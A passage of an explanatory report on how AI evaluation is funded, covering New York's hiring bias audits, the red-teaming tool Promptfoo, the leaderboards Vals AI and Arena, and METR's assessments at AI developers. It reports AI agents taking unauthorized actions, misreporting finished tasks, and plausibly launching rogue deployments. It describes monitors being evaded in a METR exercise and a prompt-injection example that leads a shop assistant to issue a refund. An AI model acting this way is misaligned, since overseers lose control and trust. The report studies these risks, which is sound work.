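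All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison shows that the department missed faults in visible audits, but not how many employers had ignored the law altogether. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, look for offenders proactively, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, although their account of the refusals is unlikely to help its sales.

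Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. That September, the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. On October 1, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the department and two other city agencies warned that businesses remain responsible when they break the law by relying on an algorithm.

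Hiring audits have not been the priority so far. In September, the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November review of the department's recent work by the law firm WilmerHale, lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but describes no case under it. The new division would be well equipped to check a bias audit if the department assigns it that work.

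### Why so few audits are visible

The simplest explanation is that few tools fall within the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. A program that only schedules interviews is clearly not covered. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right.

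But the employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and it can change the answer without changing the software. Suppose two companies use the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives 30% each to an interview and a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't, although its applicants face the same possible biases from the program. One employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behavior without producing an audit.

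Because enforcement is weak, an employer's doubtful judgment can go unchallenged. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. At an assumed audit cost of $20,000, an employer that cared only about the penalty would buy an audit if it put the yearly chance of the maximum fine above about 3.7%. Few employers would have put it that high, since most test complaints went astray and there were no proactive searches for violations. The law doesn't specify whether violations accumulate by tool, applicant or job posting, so the true maximum could be larger, but even a large penalty has little effect on employers who don't expect to be fined.

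Employers may also fear what a published audit would show. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 might invite a discrimination suit, and a lawyer could reasonably advise that the city's fine is the smaller risk. In the 2023 search, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.80, though auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer posted a report with low ratios for two groups and later took it down.

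Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.80. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 figure, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and needs only one low result to count. But many employers did publish unfavorable numbers, so fear of lawsuits can explain some missing audits but probably not most of them.

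This risk is also changing. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects rather than intent. New York State moved the other way in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that expressly allows such claims under state employment law. The amendment largely confirms what state courts already accepted, so it may not change much for employers. It also raises the risk of using a biased tool without testing it first, and an employer could respond by testing privately, through its lawyers, without publishing anything.

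Employers' discretion and weak enforcement together fit the evidence best of these explanations. The auditors' accounts suggest that some covered employers broke the law, and the Comptroller's findings show why they faced little risk of a penalty. The number of tools the law covers is unknown because the city has no list of the tools that employers use. If the department's new staff start asking employers how much weight they give to their software, and the number of posted audits then rises sharply, that would suggest that a lack of covered tools was not the main reason for the low count.

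Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois lets employers decide how to avoid that effect, whereas New York City requires a test but sets no limit on the result. Illinois employers therefore have a reason to pay for tests that find real problems, but they don't have to show anyone the results.

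### Who paid, and for what

Local Law 144 did create paying customers. Eleven auditing organizations produced the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, and Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI accounted for more than half of them. But revenue was probably small. At an assumed $20,000 per report, the market would have been worth $880,000 over 16 months, or an average of $80,000 per auditor, which would not cover the half-time support engineer in the budget above. The total would be higher if it included audits that clients bought but never posted, and lower if employers shared calculations. Several employers' reports on HireVue's interview software seemed to contain the same underlying results.

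Repeat business was also weak, even though the law requires an annual audit. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have dropped the tool or moved the report, but the audits are not yet in routine use, because about half of the buyers did not visibly repeat them. Almost all of those who did kept the same auditor.

The fee pays for the required ratios, but not for establishing whether those ratios detect bias in practice, collecting the missing demographic data or checking the auditor's work. People outside the market did most of the checking. Cornell students earned course credit for searching for reports, and researchers from several universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a donor-funded civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours collecting them. The department chose the 32 companies it reviewed from lists that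 the Cornell and ACLU researchers had published.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit each audit to the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep them all on a public website. This would move part of the cost from volunteers to the city and the employers, and let the agency see at once which employers had failed to renew their audits.

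## Promptfoo: an open-source testing tool bought by OpenAI

Promptfoo is a free program for testing applications built on language models. No law requires anyone to use it, yet it has far more visible users than New York's bias audits. An engineer wrote it for his own product work, investors paid to turn it into a company, and OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026.

### From side project to company

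Ian Webster led the engineering of language-model products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. His team's security scanners predated such products and could not, for example, catch a chatbot that made users promises it had no authority to make. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster wrote his own testing tool on nights and weekends. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the public code to April 2023. Webster started the company in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo, a former vice-president of engineering at the identity-checking firm Smile Identity.

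The prototype therefore took one engineer's spare time to build. Its author was also its first user and, unlike the first users of most academic benchmarks, had a product to release and needed the tool to keep working.

### How a test works

A developer begins with a configuration file that sets out the prompts (the instructions and questions for the model), the expected outputs and the rules for judging them, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. An online shop might include the question "Can I return shoes after 45 days?" and a rule that the answer must mention the shop's 30-day limit. Promptfoo sends the questions to one or more models and shows the answers side by side.

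Some rules are mechanical checks, such as whether the answer contains "30 days". For qualities like politeness, a second language model grades the answer against written instructions. This method can test almost anything, but the grader can make mistakes too.

Red teaming uses the same testing system with hostile messages, which the software writes itself. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, counts 134 attack generators, called plugins, each aimed at one kind of weakness. One such weakness is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the application will read, such as a product review that tells the shop's assistant to issue a refund. Promptfoo attacks the finished application as well as the model alone, so it can find faults in how the shop connected the model to its order records. When an attack succeeds, the program records it, analyzes why it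 worked and tries a refined version. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026), the report then includes a risk score from 0 to 10, based on severity, probability and impact.

Software teams commonly run automatic tests whenever a programmer proposes a change, and Promptfoo can be one of these tests. An example in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* blocks a change if fewer than 95% of the test cases pass. In the company's examples, the attack scans run once a day rather than with every proposed change.

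A team that sets this up uses the test routinely, with no regulator involved. The team also chooses its own threshold and can lower it when a deadline is close.

### The free tool, the paid version and the investors

Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* describes a free version with all the evaluation features, every supported model provider and up to 10,000 probes a month, or about 333 a night. A probe is one request to the application during red teaming. A team that ran all 134 plugins every night with five attacks each would need 20,100 probes a month and would have to pay for those above the limit. Users also pay the model companies for the answers they test.

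Larger customers negotiate a price for the paid version, which adds shared dashboards, continuous monitoring, access controls and guaranteed support. Anyone can copy the free code, but some attacks need a model to write and grade them, and running that model costs money each time. Charging for that computing lets the company capture a larger share of its product's value than the author of a published benchmark can.

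Investors paid for the company's growth. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5 million round in July 2024, and Insight Partners led an $18.4 million round a year later. The rounds total $23.4 million, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported $23.6 million. Either total is about 28 times the three-year budget of the invented insurance benchmark. Sacra puts the company's value after the second round at about $85.5 million, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites a PitchBook figure of about $119 million.

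This money covered packaging and support, which research grants seldom do. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had grown to 23 people in engineering, sales and operations. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4.6 million a year. The company had raised $18.4 million eight months before the sale, so a lack of money probably wasn't the reason it sold.

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on March 9. It planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents. The founders said the sale would give them more resources and access to research on the models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed, so the investors' return is unknown. The law firm Willkie (2026) represented Insight Partners in selling its stake. Venture funds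 eventually have to sell their shares to repay their own backers, so they pay for a tool's upkeep only until they find a buyer.

### Trying, using and paying

Promptfoo's published user numbers measure different things. *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (Webster and D'Angelo, July 2025) reported that over 125,000 developers were using the free tool. Insight Partners' press release for the same investment, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), gave the figure as "over 100,000". The later figures come from the founders' statement on the sale.

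| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who have ever used the tool | Over 350,000 | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
| Developers active each month | 130,000 | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
| Fortune 500 companies where teams rely on it | Over 25%, or more than 125 companies | March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo |
| Fortune 500 companies running the company's platform in production | Over 30 | July 2025 | Webster and D'Angelo |
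| Paying customers | No figure given | | |

About 37% of the people who had tried the tool were still active, a good rate for free software, although the founders did not define "active". A company could count towards the 25% if one small team used the free version. The 30 companies are the closest figure to a customer count, because The Next Web describes them as running the enterprise platform. If each paid $100,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, less than the estimated cost of the 23 staff.

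Downloads are a poor substitute for these numbers. In May 2025, Promptfoo had 31,829 weekly downloads on npm, a registry from which programmers install software packages. About a year later, Ecosyste.ms recorded 415,776 in a month, or roughly 97,000 a week. But the company's example of an automatic check requests the latest version each time it runs. A team that runs 20 checks on each of 20 working days could account for 400 downloads a month, so the monthly total could come from about 1,000 such teams or from some 400,000 people who each installed the tool once.

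### Why companies adopted it

Promptfoo fitted into work that developers already did. They install it with one command, keep the tests next to their code and see the results where they see other test results. To use Promptfoo, the shop in the earlier example needs only its chatbot and a list of questions, whereas a New York bias audit needs data on applicants' sex and race, which employers often lack.

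The tool was also free to try, so engineers could start using it without getting a purchase approved. Sacra describes the free version as the company's main way of finding customers. Teams had often used it on their own products before sales talks began.

Security testing gave Promptfoo a customer, since many large firms have a security department with its own budget and the power to delay a release. Webster and D'Angelo called AI security the largest obstacle for businesses launching AI applications. They had a product to sell, but others saw the same demand. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes an analyst at The Futurum Group who argued that businesses already insist on such testing before they give agents access to live systems, and that AI platforms that couldn't offer it would lose sales or have to buy a company that could.

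A data leak also hurts the company that deployed the chatbot, through lawsuits and lost customers. The company that pays for testing therefore gets most of the benefit, unlike a company that pays for a hiring audit.

Buyers can also check part of what they get. If a scan reports that a certain message makes the shop's assistant reveal another customer's address, the shop can test this by sending the message again. A clean report is much harder to judge, because the application may be safe or the attacks may be weak. The founders' statement on the sale gives numbers of users but not the share of known weaknesses that a scan finds. Someone could measure that share by planting faults in test applications and counting how many Promptfoo detects, but, as with other validation work, it is not obvious who would pay for this.

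### One vendor's tool for testing every vendor

Suppose a bank uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model for its customer service. After the sale, the bank is relying on a tool owned by one of the two vendors. This could bias the comparison even if OpenAI didn't cheat. A grading model might be more lenient towards answers written in its own style, or the Promptfoo team might write better attacks for rival models because it knows them less well and wants to understand them.

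TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a company newsletter, argued that developers had chosen the tool because it belonged to nobody. It added that the default grader for red teaming already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform. Rival developers have another reason to worry, because the hosted part of the red-teaming service may handle details of their unreleased products. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, according to The Next Web. Sacra thinks the commercial risk comes mostly from appearances, since buyers who use several models may prefer a supplier with no apparent conflict of interest, even if Promptfoo tests every model equally well.

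The main reply to critics is that Promptfoo's code is open. Its MIT license lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and OpenAI cannot take back versions already released. OpenAI said it would continue to build the open-source project, and the founders promised to keep supporting many providers. Users can also change some of the settings that worry critics. For example, Promptfoo's guide to testing Anthropic's models, *Anthropic*, explains how to have Claude do the grading in ordinary evaluations.

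The open license gives users limited protection if OpenAI neglects the project. Outsiders could start a fork, or independent copy, but someone would have to maintain it. Ecosyste.ms lists 298 contributors, but Webster and D'Angelo made 62% of all recorded changes, and both agreed to join OpenAI. A fork would also lack the computing that the company supplies for writing and grading attacks. Unhappy users could switch to another free tool, such as Garak, which the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains, or Inspect, which the British government funds.

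### What has happened since

OpenAI appears to have kept its promises so far. In June 2026, the code still had its MIT license and developers were still adding changes. The newest release dated from May 28, eleven weeks after the announcement. The project had published 411 versions in just over three years, about 11 a month, but that average doesn't show whether releases have slowed since March.

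Promptfoo has also continued to support rival models. Its guide to Anthropic models now lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so somebody was updating it in late 2026. Its example for automatic checks runs GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro side by side. Promptfoo has therefore avoided the crudest kind of favoritism, dropping competitors, but this doesn't show whether its grading is even-handed. An outsider could test that by having several models grade the same answers and checking whether the default grader favors those from OpenAI's models.

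The deal seems to have closed. In March, both companies said it was subject to the usual conditions. The project's code page on GitHub now describes Promptfoo as "part of OpenAI", although neither company seems to have published a closing date.

### Other companies that sold

Larger companies have bought several of Promptfoo's competitors. In 2025, the security firm Check Point bought Lakera, according to Sacra, and another security firm, SentinelOne, agreed to buy Prompt Security. Both startups test and protect AI applications. Cisco, which makes network equipment, had already bought Robust Intelligence and built its AI Defense product around it. These buyers can add AI testing to contracts they already have, so customers don't have to vet a new supplier. None of them is a leading seller of general-purpose AI models, so their purchases raise less of a neutrality problem than OpenAI's.

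OpenAI may buy more security firms. It was in early talks to acquire Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

Selling to a larger company therefore looks like a common outcome for venture-backed AI security tools, but these cases can't show how common. Sacra also lists Noma Security and HiddenLayer as independent competitors, and startups that failed quietly would not appear on its list. All four acquired companies sold protection against attacks. It is much less clear that investors would put $23 million into a tool for auditing hiring software, where the people harmed by a fault are not the customers.

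## Vals AI and Arena: test companies paid by the developers they test

Vals AI and Arena publish rankings of AI models and earn money from developers whose models they rank. Promptfoo's customers, by contrast, used it to test their own products, and doubts about its neutrality arose when OpenAI bought it. Vals AI tests models on realistic professional tasks that it writes and mostly keeps secret. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. University groups do this kind of work on grants, while both companies sell it to customers.

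### How Vals AI tests models

Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford, founded Vals AI in 2024. The company works with lawyers, bankers and other professionals to choose typical tasks, then builds software to grade the finished work. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test that has a model do legal research rather than pass a bar exam. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Vals AI and Promptfoo.

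Vals AI divides most of its own benchmarks into three sets of tasks. Anyone can read the first, which shows what the questions look like. Companies can license the second, a larger private set, for their own testing. The third is secret, and the published scores come only from it. Vals AI says it has statistical evidence that scores on the licensed set correlate with scores on the secret set. A developer could therefore test each draft of a model on the licensed set and expect the draft that scores highest to also get the highest published score.

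The scores come with error bars. If a model passes 60% of 200 tasks in a single run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{199}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so a rival that scores 63% may be no better. These error bars leave out the variation between one run and the next. For some benchmarks, Vals AI runs each model three times and calculates the error from the differences between runs.

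Secret tests also become too easy. In May 2026, according to Li and colleagues, Vals AI replaced CorpFin, a finance test, with one on building Excel models because CorpFin no longer separated the leading systems. Research grants rarely cover this kind of upkeep, but Vals AI can pay for it out of fees and investment.

Vals AI raised $5 million in April 2024, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. In August 2026 it raised another $40 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz that valued it at $400 million. Krishnan (2026) wrote in *Series A* that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that the number of customers had doubled. Inc. Russia reported that the staff had grown from 8 to 25 in less than a year and that the company planned to hire 10 to 15 more.

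Krishnan gave no revenue in dollars, so the eightfold growth may have started from a small base. The $40 million in new money makes revenue less urgent. At the $200,000 per person assumed earlier, 25 staff cost $5 million a year, so the new money would pay them for eight years, not counting computing bills.

Vals AI also has a new program that evaluates models for US federal agencies. An agency choosing a model has no stake in which developer scores best, and its fees could make the company less dependent on developers. The program's budget is not public, and it may be too small to reduce that dependence much yet.

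### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena's website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes feed a Bradley–Terry rating system, a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets a score $R$, and the scores predict how often model A beats model B:

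$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the score gap that fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, then A is about 140 points above C. The method predicts that A would win about 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Real results rarely fit together this neatly, so software looks for the scores that best fit all the votes.

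If a model wins 60% of 100 votes against another, the 95% range for the true gap between them is 3 to 144 rating points. With 1,000 votes and the same result, the range is 49 to 93 points. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the ranking.

However many votes Arena collects, they only show which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, arguing that voters reward answers that look impressive. Surge AI sells human evaluation in competition with Arena, and its staff's judgment isn't a neutral standard. Still, a company choosing a chatbot for tax advice would be unwise to rely on general popularity.

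### Who paid for Arena

Arena started in 2023 as a research project by students at the University of California, Berkeley. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its early funding came from donations and grants, including from Andreessen Horowitz and Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns. Google, whose models appear on the leaderboard, was therefore indirectly helping to fund Arena before it had anything to sell.

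Arena's other main input comes from volunteers, who write the questions and cast the votes in return for free use of leading models. By January 2026, Arena had more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. That much human judgment would cost far more than an academic budget could cover.

The researchers started a company in April 2025 because they wanted to keep working on the site after graduating and needed money to rebuild it. LMArena admitted at the time that it had not fully worked out its business model. Investors still put in about $100 million before the company announced another $150 million in January 2026. According to LMArena (2026), that round valued it at $1.7 billion, and one of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. Andreessen Horowitz also took part, so it now has stakes in both Arena and Vals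 AI.

Arena released its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of how the public responds to their model, samples of the underlying feedback and a guaranteed delivery date. Arena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. The product also serves businesses that build on other companies' models, and Arena promised flexible prices for nonprofits and for developers that release their models openly.

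Arena's annualized revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for the testing they use rather than a subscription, so a developer between releases can cut its spending at once. Yupp, a rival site that crowdsourced comparisons, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million, which suggests that collecting votes doesn't guarantee an income.

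### Why developers pay

Developers can appear on Arena's public leaderboard for free, but they pay for information about what to fix. A developer might learn, for example, that voters like its model's code but prefer a competitor's answers to medical questions, and then collect more medical training data. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, which supply human feedback for training models. Arena's fees come from budgets for building better models, which are far larger than budgets for legal compliance. This may be the main reason it earns so much more than New York's bias auditors.

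Scores are also useful in marketing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited Vals AI's results in their model cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. A score from an outside company is more credible than one from the developer's own tests. Vals AI can produce results within hours of getting access to a model, in time for a launch announcement.

Buyers also read the rankings. Krishnan wrote that some of the biggest corporate users of AI choose models with Vals AI's help. A developer whose model scores poorly in finance has a reason to find out why before banks see the score.

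### The dispute over private testing

Developers often test unreleased models on Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affected the ranking. It combines data on 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected sample votes from the website between January and March 2025 to count the privately tested models. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and began the study after noticing that one of its models got fewer votes than competitors' models.

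Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released its Llama 4 models, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. Arena published scores only for versions that developers released, so a developer could test many versions, release the best and leave the other scores hidden.

Picking the best of many versions can raise a score even if every version is identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly the level in the study's own tests, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

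Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, its share of Arena's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited.

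LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It calculated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also objected, fairly, to a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the versions differed. The simulated gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the study and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

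Arena also pointed out that the error ranges of the two identical models overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. New votes gradually remove the advantage, but by then the developer has already used the higher score in its launch announcement.

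Arena and the researchers counted open models differently. Arena put their share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8%, but the researchers' figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", pointing to the rules on unreleased models it had published in March 2024. But in its reply it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, so the earlier rules had evidently left this unclear.

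The Llama 4 case suggested a problem besides chance. Meta had submitted a version customized to please voters, different from the one it released to the public. According to Surge AI, this version answered a question about the time with a long list of options, bold text and emojis. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that Arena would update its rules.

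Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena's rules of October 2026 clearly adopt only one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: Arena sends the results to the developer privately and removes the model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted: developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
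| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Not adopted as such: public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted, for models no longer in the voting |

In 2025, Arena said it would mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. It has since gone further, and now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release until enough new votes come in. This deals with lucky scores if readers notice the label. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough.

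Readers still can't tell whether a high score came from one attempt or 27. Willison criticized Arena's first replies for this, arguing that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful evidence. Arena could easily fix much of this by printing the number of versions tested next to each score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still reported 27 private versions from one provider in its abstract.

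### What secrecy protects and what it hides

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats both public voting sites and companies with secret tests as private evaluators, because both hide part of their method. Vals AI keeps its test questions secret. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but it hides the scores of unreleased models.

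Hiding the questions helps keep them out of training data, where some of SWE-bench Verified's questions ended up. It also lets Vals AI charge for licenses, since companies would not pay for tasks they could download for free.

But secrecy makes bad questions harder to find. The outsider who found unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro could do so only because the tasks were public. Nobody can check Vals AI's test set this way without the company's permission. If the grading software wrongly rejects a correct contract summary, the developer sees only a lower score and can't point out the mistake. The public sample helps, but Vals AI chooses it, and the hidden tasks may have flaws that the sample doesn't.

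Vals AI can't keep its private test questions completely secret, because it has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. It limits the number of runs on its private sets, which reduces the risk that developers will collect the questions.

The licensed set poses a harder problem. The better its scores predict scores on the secret set, the more useful it is to developers, and the more they can gain by tuning their models to it. Some of that gain would be real skill at financial analysis, and some would be familiarity with how Vals AI writes its tasks. A test of the same skill by a different organization could help separate the two.

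Vals AI could let outside experts check its hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Three one-hour reviews per task, as in the earlier budget, would cost $60,000 for 200 tasks, which a company with $40 million could afford. But Vals AI would then be choosing and paying its own examiners, so it would be better for a group of customers to appoint them. Vals AI could also publish old tests after replacing them, so that outsiders could check past scores without spoiling the current tests.

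### The comparison with a college entrance exam

Krishnan compares developers who pay for Vals AI's tests to students who pay the College Board to take the SAT, the US college entrance exam, according to Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar en evaluación*.

A developer pays Vals AI for testing much as a student pays the College Board to take an exam. Both pay whatever the score, and both learn where they need to improve. The College Board keeps upcoming questions secret and has a strong reason to grade honestly, because colleges would ignore an exam that gave high marks to anyone who paid. Vals AI has a similar reason, because its scores are useful to developers only while buyers trust them.

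The comparison with the College Board is weaker on the balance of power. About two million students in each US graduating class take the SAT, so the College Board loses little by annoying any one of them. Few companies build leading AI models. If five developers supplied half of Vals AI's revenue in equal shares, losing one would cost it a tenth of its income. A developer could influence Vals AI without asking for a better score, by objecting to a planned test or delaying access to its next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and AI companies, which have no uniform set of rules to follow.

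The College Board is a nonprofit whose members are schools and colleges, so the institutions that use its scores have a say in how it is run, while Vals AI answers to investors. The College Board also publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict college grades. The equivalent for Vals AI would be evidence that law firms get better work from models with higher scores, which would be more useful to buyers than another leaderboard.

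Li and colleagues prefer to compare Vals AI to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P and to financial auditors. Those firms also take payment from the companies they examine, and the ratings failures before the 2008 financial crisis make the comparison less reassuring than Li and colleagues intend.

### Tests that no developer orders

One month of Arena's revenue in mid-2026 would have paid for ten of the hypothetical insurance benchmarks budgeted earlier, including two years of upkeep for each. Money for evaluation exists, but most of it probably goes to tests that help developers improve or sell their models. A test of whether chatbots give poor families correct advice has fewer likely buyers.

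Vals AI has built some tests of this kind with partners. It developed Public Benefits Bench, which covers questions about SNAP, the US food-aid program, with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America. In November 2026 it released a study of financial advice with NextLadder Ventures, which had invested in the company three months earlier. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) reports that general-purpose models still left out important information. Developers have less reason to pay someone to publicize such a fault than to fix it once it is public.

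Safety tests are a partial exception. When Vals AI announced its funding, it released a benchmark of cyberattack skills and, with the cloud company CoreWeave, an index of progress towards self-improving AI. It is also working on tests related to mental health. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists an Alignment Index from October 2026, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively report that they have finished a task. Both companies can pay for such work while investors' money lasts and commercial testing grows, but a safety index without paying customers would be easy to cut if income fell.

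Neither company's rankings measure how a developer behaves, such as whether it guards an unreleased model properly or follows its own safety rules. Outsiders can't learn that by sending questions to a model. They would need access to the developer's staff and internal records.

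## METR and the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has obtained some of that access. It studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors pay for most of its work. Unlike Vals AI and Arena, it refuses fees from the companies it examines, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records.

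### From pilot tests to a risk report

METR began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Its early pilots tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR later corrected people who took these tests for audits. The team worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the release. OpenAI also didn't let the team train GPT-4 further on particular tasks or test the final version, so the team could have missed abilities that a little extra training would have revealed.

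In September 2023, the project announced that it would become independent and described responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to the safeguards it will need once tests show its models have certain abilities. It took the name METR that December. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. These policies created demand for evaluations, because a developer can't follow one without measuring its models. They did not settle whether outsiders should do the measuring or who should pay them.

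METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment closer to an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR mainly examined whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing or permitting it.

METR used its own benchmarks and others', along with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also examined incidents that the companies had reported privately. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the software meant to catch such agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able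 to read the researcher's notes, and today's models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

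The four companies volunteered for what METR called a pilot. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, which it considers more promising than examining each model when it goes on sale, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. Periodic assessments are also easier to budget for, because the evaluator knows roughly when the next one will come and how many people it will need.

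### Which METR tests developers now meet regularly

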